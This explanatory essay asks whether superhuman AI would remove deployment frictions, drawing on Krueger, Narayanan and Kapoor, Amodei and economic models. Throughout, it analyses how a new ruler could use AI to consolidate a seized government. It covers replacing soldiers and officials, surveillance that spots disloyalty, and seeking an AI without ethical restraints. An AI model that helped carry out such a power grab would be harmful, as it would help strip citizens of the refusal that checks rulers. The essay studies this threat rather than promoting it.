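# Would superhuman AI remove the frictions of integration, logistics and deployment?

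## The claim, the setting and four kinds of friction

In the debate over how fast artificial intelligence will change the world, friction is anything that delays the practical use of a capability that already exists. A hospital can buy a program that reads scans as well as a specialist and still spend months connecting it to patient records, training staff and agreeing who is responsible for its mistakes. Economists separate a technology's invention from its diffusion, or spread into use across organisations and society, and the gap can be long. Electric power is the usual example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that dynamos barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little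 from electricity until they redesigned whole plants around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with its large economic effects arriving over decades.

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, accepts that frictions will matter for the AI of the foreseeable future but denies that they will matter much for later AI. In *The real AI deploys itself* (2025) he lists four that people commonly cite: AI may have to learn from real-world trials, businesses have to learn how to fit it into their work, leaders are slow to trust it, and regulation or bureaucracy gets in the way. He argues that enough expert labour can already reduce all four, but that such labour is scarce. An AI at least as good as the best human scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists would end the scarcity. The same reasoning extends to factories and freight. If AI can write the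 code for integration (making separate systems, records, machines and organisations work together), design the plant and schedule the lorries, then the delays that people now blame on those tasks should disappear.

The reply depends on why delays exist. Abundant expertise will end a delay that exists because nobody clever enough has had time to deal with it, but it may do little about one that exists because concrete has to cure or a general has to give approval. Nobody can settle the question for frictions in general, so each delay has to be considered separately.

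### Why speed matters to a new ruler

A slow roll-out of AI costs a company money, but it may cause people who have just seized a government to lose power. Consolidation is the period after a seizure of power in which new rulers make their initial control hard to reverse, and during it they need a great many people to follow orders.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a broad workforce for income. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats need humans to carry out repression, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. All of these people can refuse. In Daniel Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example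 of Ghana, where discontent across society led a military regime to hand back power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence. A ruler could replace strikers with AI workers, and later replace even the loyal supporters who had helped him gain power. Their claim is about technical feasibility, not how long the replacement would take, and they do not expect full automation to happen overnight.

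Frictions matter politically because, during that interval, soldiers can stay in barracks, officials can mislay files and dockworkers can walk out. A regime that would need six years to replace its tax officials has to bargain with them, whereas it could ignore them if replacing them took six weeks. A ruler might also shorten the interval by using AI to manage people rather than replace them, checking every official's work and identifying who is stalling. Amodei worries about a system that reads billions of conversations and detects pockets of disloyalty before they grow. Managing people this way takes far fewer machines than replacing them, though somebody still has to act on what the system finds.

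A usurper also faces a different mix of frictions than a company does. He can quickly abolish a regulator, so delays that come only from rules shrink, but people who would have cooperated with an employer may obstruct him. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their case for slow diffusion needs further argument before it applies to armies.

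### The four kinds and the test

Delays differ in what would end them.

- A cognitive friction is a delay that unlimited expert thought alone, with no other resource added, would remove. Working out why two databases disagree about the same customer is a typical case.
- A physical friction lasts until materials, machines, energy or transport are in place. A finished factory without a transformer produces nothing.
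- A social friction lasts until particular people consent, obey, cooperate or trust.
- A time-bound friction comes from a process with a minimum duration, even when materials and consent are at hand. A trial that measures survival after one year takes at least a year.

Friction is cognitive to the extent that unlimited expert thought alone would shorten the delay. The test is to imagine ten thousand of the best engineers, lawyers and planners in a sealed room, with every relevant document but able to send out only advice and software. If the delay would disappear, it is entirely cognitive. If it would only shrink, the part that remains depends on a physical thing, a person or the passage of time. Amodei proposed a similar test in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted, he suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a task,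 "and on what timescale". He compared this to an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots.

The test is hard to apply in some cases. If engineers get round a motor shortage by redesigning a drone to take a motor already in a warehouse, a delay that looked physical was partly cognitive. The test therefore needs to specify the goal and the available resources, because a motor shortage has no single classification without them.

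Persuasion is harder to classify. Better arguments may win consent sooner, and Krueger expects AI salespeople with outstanding emotional intelligence to win it. The delay is still social because it ends only when somebody agrees, and how much skill can shorten it is an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which is often what a usurper would need to do.

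Replacing people who refuse to cooperate changes the kind of friction a new ruler faces. When the clerks of a finance ministry refuse to work, he has a social problem. If software can keep the ledgers, the problem becomes largely cognitive, apart from any passwords and unwritten know-how the clerks took with them. Replacing a garrison that refuses to march turns a social problem into a physical one, because the ruler has to obtain robots. On this reading, the premise of *AI-Enabled Coups* is that AI would let a ruler trade social friction for other kinds. Whether this saves him time depends on how long the other kinds last.

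### Two ordinary delays, taken apart

Most real delays involve more than one kind of friction, as truck deliveries show. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of how much of a truck driver's work isn't driving. Drivers keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs, sometimes load and unload, deal with customers and paperwork, and may wait hours for a free delivery bay.

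The paperwork is close to purely cognitive, provided that the customer accepts documents a machine has filled in. Better scheduling of all the lorries due that day would shorten the wait for a bay, but only if competing hauliers will share their arrival times, and past a certain point the depot has too few bays. Unloading takes people or robots, and the drive takes at least the distance divided by a safe speed. Saving time on one step also does not always shorten the whole job. If a driver fills in forms while queuing for a bay, removing the forms does not get the driver home any earlier, because they are not on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the shortest possible duration of the job.

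The other case concerns deployment in medicine. Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor trace part of the failure to one of the inputs, which recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. This meant that during validation the model could use the doctor's response to the illness it was supposed to predict.

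A careful enough expert with access to the design could have found that mistake at a desk, so that part of the delay was cognitive, although Narayanan and Kapoor stress that such errors are hard to catch in complex models. Confirming a repair takes longer, because a hospital has to run the corrected tool on new patients and wait until enough of them fall ill to measure how many cases it misses. More thought can't shorten that wait. Physicians who have learned to ignore the alerts must also start to trust them again. Ordering the original tool into every hospital by decree would have avoided the wait for approval but not the false alerts.

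The two sides sometimes disagree about which kind of friction caused a delay. Electrified factories needed new layouts, new buildings, and new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the changes in organisation "could only be developed through experimentation across industries", which would make much of the 40 years time-bound. Krueger's position implies that less of the delay was time-bound, because good scientists learn a great deal from few experiments by thinking hard about which ones to run, and an AI at least as good would also need few. We can't know whether ten thousand sealed-off geniuses in 1890 would have worked out the production line on paper, but it seems likely that they would have saved some of the decades and not all.

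### Three assumptions about the AI

People in this debate often make quite different assumptions about superhuman AI, and those assumptions determine which frictions apply.

The most modest assumption is abundant expert-level AI, meaning systems that match top professionals and that anyone can copy cheaply. People would no longer have to wait for experts. Krueger's central argument needs only this assumption, because it rests on the scarcity of skilled labour, though he also describes stronger systems, writing of "superhuman" scientists and "hyperpersuasive" lobbyists.

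A stronger assumption is AI far beyond experts, able to find designs and plans that no human team would have found. The term superhuman AI fits this case best, meaning AI that exceeds top human experts at nearly all cognitive work and runs in many fast copies. Amodei's "powerful AI" comes close. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and runs in millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software it works with, may limit it. At 100 times human speed, one day yields more than three months of thinking, but a cargo that takes six weeks by sea still takes six weeks.

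The remaining assumption adds capable robots to either of these. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explicitly assume AI that surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and also controls robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that humanoid robots now cost about $18 an hour to run, and that the figure could fall below $1 once production scales up. They also grant that matching humans at every task would take significant technological progress. Robots would remove a good deal of physical friction, but somebody or something has to build, ship, charge and repair them. An argument that starts with the robots already deployed therefore assumes away much of what is in dispute.

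The assumptions that must hold for a new ruler to replace people with AI differ by occupation. Expert-level AI might be enough to take over the files of a tax office, but replacing an infantry company or a shift of miners requires machines, however good the planning.

Some of the integration may already be done when such AI arrives. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Krueger's post expected a "Kinda Fake AI" to come first, uneven in its abilities and laborious to integrate, but worth the trouble for large companies and new ones. The commenter thought much of the adapting would be over by the time anything stronger appeared. Krueger found this overoptimistic about the very near term. If the commenter is broadly right, though, a ruler who seized power later would inherit systems that others had already connected, and would face less of the integration delay.

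### What evidence there can be

As of October 2026, nobody has observed an AI that exceeds top experts at nearly all cognitive work, with or without robots, or a government trying to run on one, so all the evidence is indirect. Conceptual arguments can expose hidden assumptions but provide no measurements. Formal models from economics and project planning estimate how much extra thought would help, but the estimates depend on quantities that researchers can only guess at for AI of this kind. Experiments with present systems involve real tasks but weaker AI. Firms' records and surveys show where adoption stalls today, among people who mostly want it to succeed.

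Historical cases involve higher stakes. Wartime production and other hurried building programmes show which delays could be reduced when governments supplied large amounts of money, talent and authority, though humans did all the thinking. Trials and other slow forms of learning show which processes people have tried and failed to speed up. The records of past regimes show how far new rulers depended on officials, files and obedience, though none had software that could replace an official. Evidence from today's AI probably overstates the cognitive frictions a stronger system would face, while evidence from willing firms probably understates the social frictions a usurper would face.

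## Arguments over whether intelligence can remove outside limits

In *The real AI deploys itself*, Krueger argues from the scarcity of expert labour that an AI able to supply such labour in bulk could make deployment "lightning-quick". This follows only if frictions keep falling as labour is added. More labour may remove a friction, cutting the delay to roughly nothing, or only shrink it, leaving a delay that further work doesn't reduce. People can also bypass a friction by reaching their goal another way that avoids the delay, but anyone who takes the old route still meets it. A bypass takes time to build and may have frictions of its own.

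### Krueger's four frictions

Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, says an AI could choose its trials as well as good scientists do, and that many copies of it could learn from them at once and pool the results. Suppose a project needs six two-month rounds of trials, each depending on the result of the one before. Better choices might reduce the friction by cutting six rounds to two, and a year's work to four months. Extra copies can't shorten those four months, because the second round has to wait for the first, and the project can't take less than two months without a different kind of trial. Krueger also assumes that somebody permits the trials, and he grants that regulation could block some of them as dangerous or unethical.

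On integration, Krueger expects the AI to learn a job as a star recruit does, by shadowing staff and asking about their work. AI companies could also offer free consultants and a free month's trial. Unlike a recruit, the AI can be copied, so if one copy learns how an insurer's Leeds office settles claims, the copies in forty other offices can know it the same day, provided that the offices work alike. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that learning transfers so easily. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, practical know-how that nobody has written down, so the learning may have to happen again in each industry and sometimes in each organisation. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with an AI company. This friction could nearly disappear where good written procedures exist. Elsewhere it shrinks to the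 time needed to learn the unwritten part from the people who know it, and Krueger assumes they will share it.

His argument about trust combines two mechanisms. A persuasive AI salesperson would shorten the wait for a manager's consent, and managers who still prefer the human touch would face "immense pressure" once their competitors adopted AI. Competition can bypass these managers' doubts without changing their minds, because they lose business to firms that have adopted AI, but this works only where customers can switch to a competitor.

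Krueger similarly argues that AI lobbyists would resist new regulation and AI strategists would find ways around the remaining bureaucracy. The precedent cited is Uber, which openly broke laws to expand its network until it had so many loyal customers that opposing it looked like a losing move for politicians. But Uber bypassed the legal process rather than speeding it up, and it depended on its passengers' goodwill to do so.

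Plentiful expert labour can also create friction. Krueger concedes this when he mentions a non-profit that exposes a company for breaking the rules. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The real AI deploys itself* observed that even a weaker AI could cheaply drag out legal proceedings, letting a company work in a grey area for longer. A regulator, a union or a rival could use the same tactic, and if both sides have tireless lawyers, there's no obvious reason to expect shorter lawsuits. Krueger thinks speed would win because AI companies get the technology first and everyone who wants to slow them down has to catch up. The same argument would favour delay if the people who wanted it got good systems early.

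### Limits that better design does not touch

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to its economic effect into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They suggest that herding around fashionable ideas and the cost of computing power slow this stage. Innovation means building products with those methods. Poor reliability limits it, since a system can pass tests and still make too many serious mistakes in real work. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and people change their habits slowly. Diffusion across society can require new kinds of firm, new norms and new laws. Innovation and diffusion also reinforce each other, so slow diffusion delays the next round of products.

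This picture leads them to their sharpest disagreement with Krueger. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many limits on AI lie outside AI systems, so recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating loop, would still run into them. One of their examples of a stuck institution is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century although the consequences of failing to modernise have become plain. It has lacked the coordination and reform it needs to change, not more capable computers.

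Krueger can accept that an AI doesn't change a medical licensing rule just by doubling its own skill. His AI would work on the rule directly by drafting the application, answering the reviewers and lobbying the legislature. The claim doesn't settle whether outside limits would yield to that kind of work. On that question, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on past technologies such as electricity and computers, but in those cases humans did nearly all the work, and good ones were always in short supply. They also doubt that AI will do much better than people who use AI. If they are right, superhuman lobbyists are fanciful, but Krueger's point about scarcity still holds, because cheap copies of an excellent lobbyist would be plentiful.

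Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence suggests that design can sometimes get round a human limit. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as evidence that people don't necessarily use a capability they have access to. They also report that use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Users hadn't changed their habits, because the new product no longer required them to. One release had bypassed a friction that months of availability had not. But this was an easy case, since the remedy lay wholly within software that one company controlled, and no similar release could have modernised air traffic control.

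In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason for caution. They say they repeatedly find that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are unlikely to be the bottlenecks, because earlier technology has already captured many of the available gains, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks from easing. For example, a law firm that drafts contracts in seconds still has to wait for the other side to sign. Economists have formal models of this problem.

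### Whose pace counts

Scott Alexander, a doctor and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks they looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor holds meetings, pays the vendor, hires specialists to connect the tool and trains its doctors. Meanwhile, doctors type treatment plans into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

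Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that count included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Both sides' figures are now old. Even if Alexander's number is right, the doctors bypassed integration rather than completing it. A chatbot that sees what a doctor types can comment on a treatment plan, but it can't watch every patient on the ward overnight because nobody has connected it to the monitors.

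His other reply on speed is that the only adopters that matter in his scenario are the AI companies themselves, governments (above all politicians and their staff) and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Among government employees, one survey found that 51% used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Once the companies had superintelligence, they could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Of all the arguments in this debate, this one is the most relevant to somebody who has seized a state, because it concerns the people who hold power and allows other institutions to adopt AI slowly. But a ministry whose officials draft memos with a chatbot is still far from being able to run without them, and the AI Futures Project essay concedes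 that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require new robots and refitted factories. Alexander expects AI to help lower those barriers and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons.

Alexander also disputes that learning has a fixed speed. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, and they attribute the difference to the danger of practising on real roads. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. He concludes that the cars were slow to learn because they used data inefficiently, which can improve. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected on the AI Futures Project site that learners find even very counterintuitive manoeuvres natural, which suggests that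 they bring a lot of prior knowledge to their first lesson. On that view, the twenty hours are only the last stage of a much longer education. The objection weakens Alexander's comparison more than his conclusion, since an AI could acquire prior knowledge too. He shows that the amount of practice can shrink, but not that each hour of practice can be sped up.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because, they said, he had misidentified their disagreement. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as decisive, whereas they barely discuss it because they think outside bottlenecks would remain. In a footnote to the *AI as Normal Technology* guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly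 wrong. This leaves the reader with less reassurance about the strongest kinds of AI than the main text offers. Later exchanges have tended to accept some parts of the thesis and reject others. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), for example, accepts that diffusion is slow where safety is critical but rejects the word "normal", for reasons that overlap heavily with Alexander's.

### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

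In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. One of the five limits he lists is the speed of the outside world, where cells grow at a fixed rate, people take time to answer, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. Another is missing data, as in particle physics, where he doubts that superintelligence would do drastically better than today's physicists, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. The others include human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, and the laws of physics, which are absolute.

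The remaining item on Amodei's list, intrinsic complexity, limits what anyone can know, whereas the four kinds of friction all cause delays. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten days of useful forecast, and a better mind working from the same measurement gains little. Amodei suspects that economies behave a bit like chaotic systems, and he is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, the difficulty of running an economy from the centre without market prices to show what people want. He also reports a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who suggested that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to have enough centralised knowledge to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

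Amodei expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to increasingly work around them over time. It might produce laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, provide instruments to collect missing data, or help create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Somebody would have to develop or set up each of these workarounds before it saved any time.

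Amodei's optimism rests partly on evidence that biology has lost years because scientists lacked insight. They had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a component of the bacterial immune system, but took about 25 more years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. Some of the 25 years may have been spent waiting for other tools, and he acknowledges that discoveries in general can depend on them. He is less confident about economies, where human constraints matter more. Even for medicine, he guesses that perhaps half of the benefits could reasonably reach the poorest countries in five to ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted him on Marginal Revolution, expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections and existing institutions will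 constrain it more.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay made the opposite criticism, that he underestimates AI. One complained that he seems to assume a million systems will stay only somewhat smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, when they might become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Another pointed to his footnote predicting that AI will keep getting smarter quickly but that factors other than intelligence will limit its effect. That commenter disagreed, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks could not be sped up or circumvented, when AI could devote more intellectual labour to a topic than civilisation ever has. Another suggestion was that human-like robots would make experiments at least ten times faster than human hands can.

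These objections are strong against the claim that a limit is permanent, but much weaker against a forecast that it will last another two years. One can accept that a way around the limit probably exists and still doubt that it will be ready that soon, since the robots need a factory, and the factory needs machine tools and electricity. AI far beyond the best experts would presumably find faster ways around a limit than AI that matches them. How much faster depends on particular supply chains and construction times, and neither Amodei nor his critics work through a specific case.

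### When the adopter gives orders

Krueger's hopes for trust and regulation depend heavily on competition, and a government has no competitor at home. Taxpayers who dislike a slow revenue office can't take their taxes to a faster one, so an official who distrusts the new software keeps his job until someone dismisses him. A ruler can do that much faster than a market would, but may then get worse information about how the office works, because the official's unwritten knowledge leaves with him and Krueger's AI needs people who are willing to explain what they do. A clerk ordered to train his own replacement for a regime he hates can recite the manual accurately and leave out the phone calls that make the system work.

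Rules and limits on experiment constrain a usurper less than they constrain a company. Narayanan and Kapoor count the social cost of experiments on people and organisations among the hard limits on learning, and say that societies probably will not, and should not, let such experiments scale up rapidly. A ruler who did not care about those costs would face a weaker limit. Some of the limits Amodei describes are also ethical, since he assumes that a well-behaved AI would avoid breaking laws, harming people or disrupting society. A usurper would look for a system without those restraints. Amodei also says that the technologies societies have truly held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions, while individuals eventually adopt most useful things. A ruler who made those decisions alone could allow many of these technologies.

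Krueger expects fast uptake partly because market forces and individuals' own choices would reveal where AI is worth using. A ruler who imposes AI by decree replaces thousands of such trials with his own guesses, and if Amodei is right about the complexity of economies, better planning software only partly makes up for the loss. Pressure from rival states might add some urgency, though a threatened ruler has reasons to put loyalty ahead of efficiency.

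The arguments also apply differently to taking power and to keeping it. In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan separate their claim about slow economic effects from their views on misuse, because an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson, with whom they were arguing, accepted the economic claim but still feared the dangers. Like other attackers, a plotter who uses AI to break into a military network or forge a broadcast avoids most of the speed limits. Once in power, he has to pay salaries, run ports and collect taxes, and his government can adopt AI for that work only gradually, as any large organisation would.

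## What economic and planning models imply

A government that uses AI for part of a job saves time only on that part. The limit on the overall speed-up is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with work that can be divided among them. If a fraction s of a job's duration cannot be shortened, the whole job can go at most 1/s times faster, however fast the rest becomes. That limit is about 3.3 when s is 0.3 and 20 when s is 0.05. Further speed-ups to the rest of the job add less and less. With 30% of the time fixed, doing everything else ten times faster makes the job 2.7 times faster, and doing it a hundred times faster raises that only to about 3.26.

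Krueger and his critics could therefore agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about deployment, because they assume different values of s. Amdahl's law also implies that AI far beyond the best experts would speed up a job little more than cheap expert-level AI would, unless it can shrink the fixed part. But the law treats a job as a single sequence of set steps, while most projects have several sequences running at once and people can change the plan.

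### An invented customs system

In an invented example, a new ruler wants a national customs system that picks out suspicious cargo without relying on the old inspectors. A software team spends four months getting access to the customs service's data, which depends on officials' consent. It then spends eight months connecting the code to the ports' systems and three on a trial with real ships. Meanwhile, an equipment team spends four months designing scanners, ten having them manufactured and four installing them. Once both teams have finished, joint acceptance takes another two months.

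| Step | Friction | Months as planned | Cognitive steps at zero | Cognitive steps at zero, existing scanners reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | social | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Connecting code | cognitive | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Live trial | time-bound | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Software branch | | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Scanner design | cognitive | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Manufacture | physical | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Installation | physical | 4 | 4 | 0 |
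| Scanner branch | | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Joint acceptance | mainly social | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole project | | 20 | 16 | 9 |

The plan loses twelve months of cognitive work, but the project finishes only four months sooner. Eight of those months were coding, which was not on the critical path because the software team would have finished three months before the scanners. Only four of the 20 months on the critical path are cognitive, so s is 0.8 and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20/16, or 1.25.

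Now suppose someone discovers that the ports' existing scanners produce images good enough for the new software. The project no longer needs the scanner branch and takes nine months, which saves another seven. Making every cognitive step instant saved only four, so redesigning a project can save more than speeding up its steps. But the savings from the two changes depend on each other. If the ports reuse their old scanners but the coding still takes eight months, the project takes 17 months, a saving of only three. Together the changes save 11 months.

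Noticing the old scanners takes expert thought, and ten thousand engineers in a sealed room could do it from an equipment list. This supports Krueger, since a very capable AI's largest contribution may be a plan that nobody had considered. But the plan works only if the ports have scanners, and in a country without any, the ruler still waits 16 months.

The remaining nine months contain no cognitive friction. A ruler can threaten the officials who hold the data, and if they hand it over in one month instead of four, the project takes six months. If they stall and access takes 12 months, the project takes 17 even with instant coding, and reusing the scanners no longer saves anything.

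### Intelligence with a fixed stock of machines

Economists ask a similar question about whole economies, with output in place of duration. They describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector and combine the two with a function of this standard form:

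Y = (aP^r + (1 − a)I^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input, and a is the weight on the physical input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula is called a constant-elasticity production function because σ stays the same whatever the quantities of the inputs. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits output.

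If σ = 0.5 and the weights are equal, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2PI/(P + I). With one unit of each input, output is also one. Doubling intelligence raises output to 1.33, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82. As intelligence grows without limit, output approaches two, so a country with the same lorries and power stations could at most double its output. That would still be a huge gain by ordinary standards, and tenfold intelligence would achieve most of it.

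The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With equal weights and an equal start, unlimited intelligence raises output by only 26% if σ is 0.25, but sixteenfold if σ is 0.8. If σ is one or more, there is no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu use a value below one, taken from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in manufacturing. This is a reasonable stand-in, but the estimates come from factories run by people, and nobody has been able to measure how well superhuman planning can make up for missing machines. The value probably varies by task, since better routing can replace some lorries but cannot replace a bridge.

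Kording and Marinescu want to reduce the dispute between economists and AI researchers to the values of parameters such as σ. Economists can defend a forecast of modest growth by assuming that physical and intelligence outputs are complements, while AI researchers who expect explosive growth need them to be good substitutes. Kording and Marinescu's physical sector covers more than physical friction, because it includes any work that must be done in person, such as surgery, classroom teaching and live courtroom advocacy. Some of that work may stay with humans because people want a human there.

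The ceiling also assumes that the physical input stays the same while intelligence grows. This is close to true for a ruler's first months in power, since the country still has the ports, vehicles and generators it had when he took over. The assumption becomes much less realistic over several years.

### Weak links and bottleneck tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary, with an elasticity of substitution below one. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. Because the tasks are complements, unlimited output on 99% of them still gives a finite total. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks weak links, and the ones that improve slowest limit total output.

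They fitted this model to American data and estimate that machines' productivity grew at least five percentage points a year faster than workers' and general productivity combined. Most of the benefit of automation therefore came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, the private business sector would have had essentially no productivity growth from then to 2023.

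When Jones and Tonetti run the model forward, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Their three paths look very similar for 75 years, although one leads to infinite income in a finite time and another to permanently slow growth because a few tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti warn that their results are very preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and they call this the weak link in their own work. More importantly here, the model's parameters reflect how quickly automation spread in past decades, so the 4% is not a forecast of what would follow if superhuman AI arrived suddenly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching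 only 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner. If he is right about the timing, most of the weak links could disappear within years instead of decades, but those that remained would still limit output.

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, applies the same idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He shows that a small improvement in AI speeds up progress in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on machines. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on them, AI that is 10% better at its existing tasks speeds up progress by about 2%. Further improvements in the same tasks bring less, because the machines' share of spending falls as they get better. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI also takes over more tasks. This gives a formula for the returns to intelligence that Amodei asked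 about, and it implies that an AI that can run the whole experiment would speed up progress more than one that only designs it brilliantly.

Weak links matter less if AI can eventually do every essential task. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from that assumption, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability of computing power to perform all economically valuable work. It separates the bottleneck work that growth needs from other, supplementary work. In this model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, growth follows the growth of computing power, and wages' share of income falls towards zero. People may keep some supplementary jobs because nobody bothers to automate them. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth".

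Bara (2025), *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption in Restrepo's model so that physical tasks take far more computing power to automate than cognitive ones. This reflects Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking and grasping are harder to automate than mathematics. In Bara's worked example, computing power grows by about 22% a year, and an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92.

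Those dates depend on the growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, the same arithmetic would give a little over three years for cognitive work and about 27 for physical work. The ten-million-fold gap is Bara's rough estimate, and better robot control methods could narrow it. His more general result is that if even one essential physical task can never be automated, labour permanently keeps a share of income and a source of bargaining power.

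Restrepo defines bottlenecks by their effect on growth, and a ruler would define them differently. A ruler can let much of the economy stagnate, as many autocrats have, but still needs people to guard the armoury and keep the capital supplied with electricity. The tasks essential to a ruler are probably fewer and more physical than those essential to a growing economy.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. Large economic gains require automating the vast majority of the links, whereas someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, such as by hacking the financial system. Once a plotter governs, his opponents can exploit the same weakness by breaking a single link.

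### When checking is the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose that people's capacity to check AI's output would remain a limit even if AI could do nearly all measurable work. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly as computing power gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, with the cost of verifying the result, which falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The growing gap creates tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

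Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, and firms that automate junior jobs stop training future experts.

In this model, firms find it profitable to deploy systems that nobody has verified, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. The need for verification therefore limits how much AI a society can use well, but it doesn't imply that deployment will be slow, since anyone willing to use AI badly can deploy it unverified. For example, a ruler in a hurry could let unverified software assess every tax return in the country next month and learn whether it worked only afterwards, from revenue figures or public unrest.

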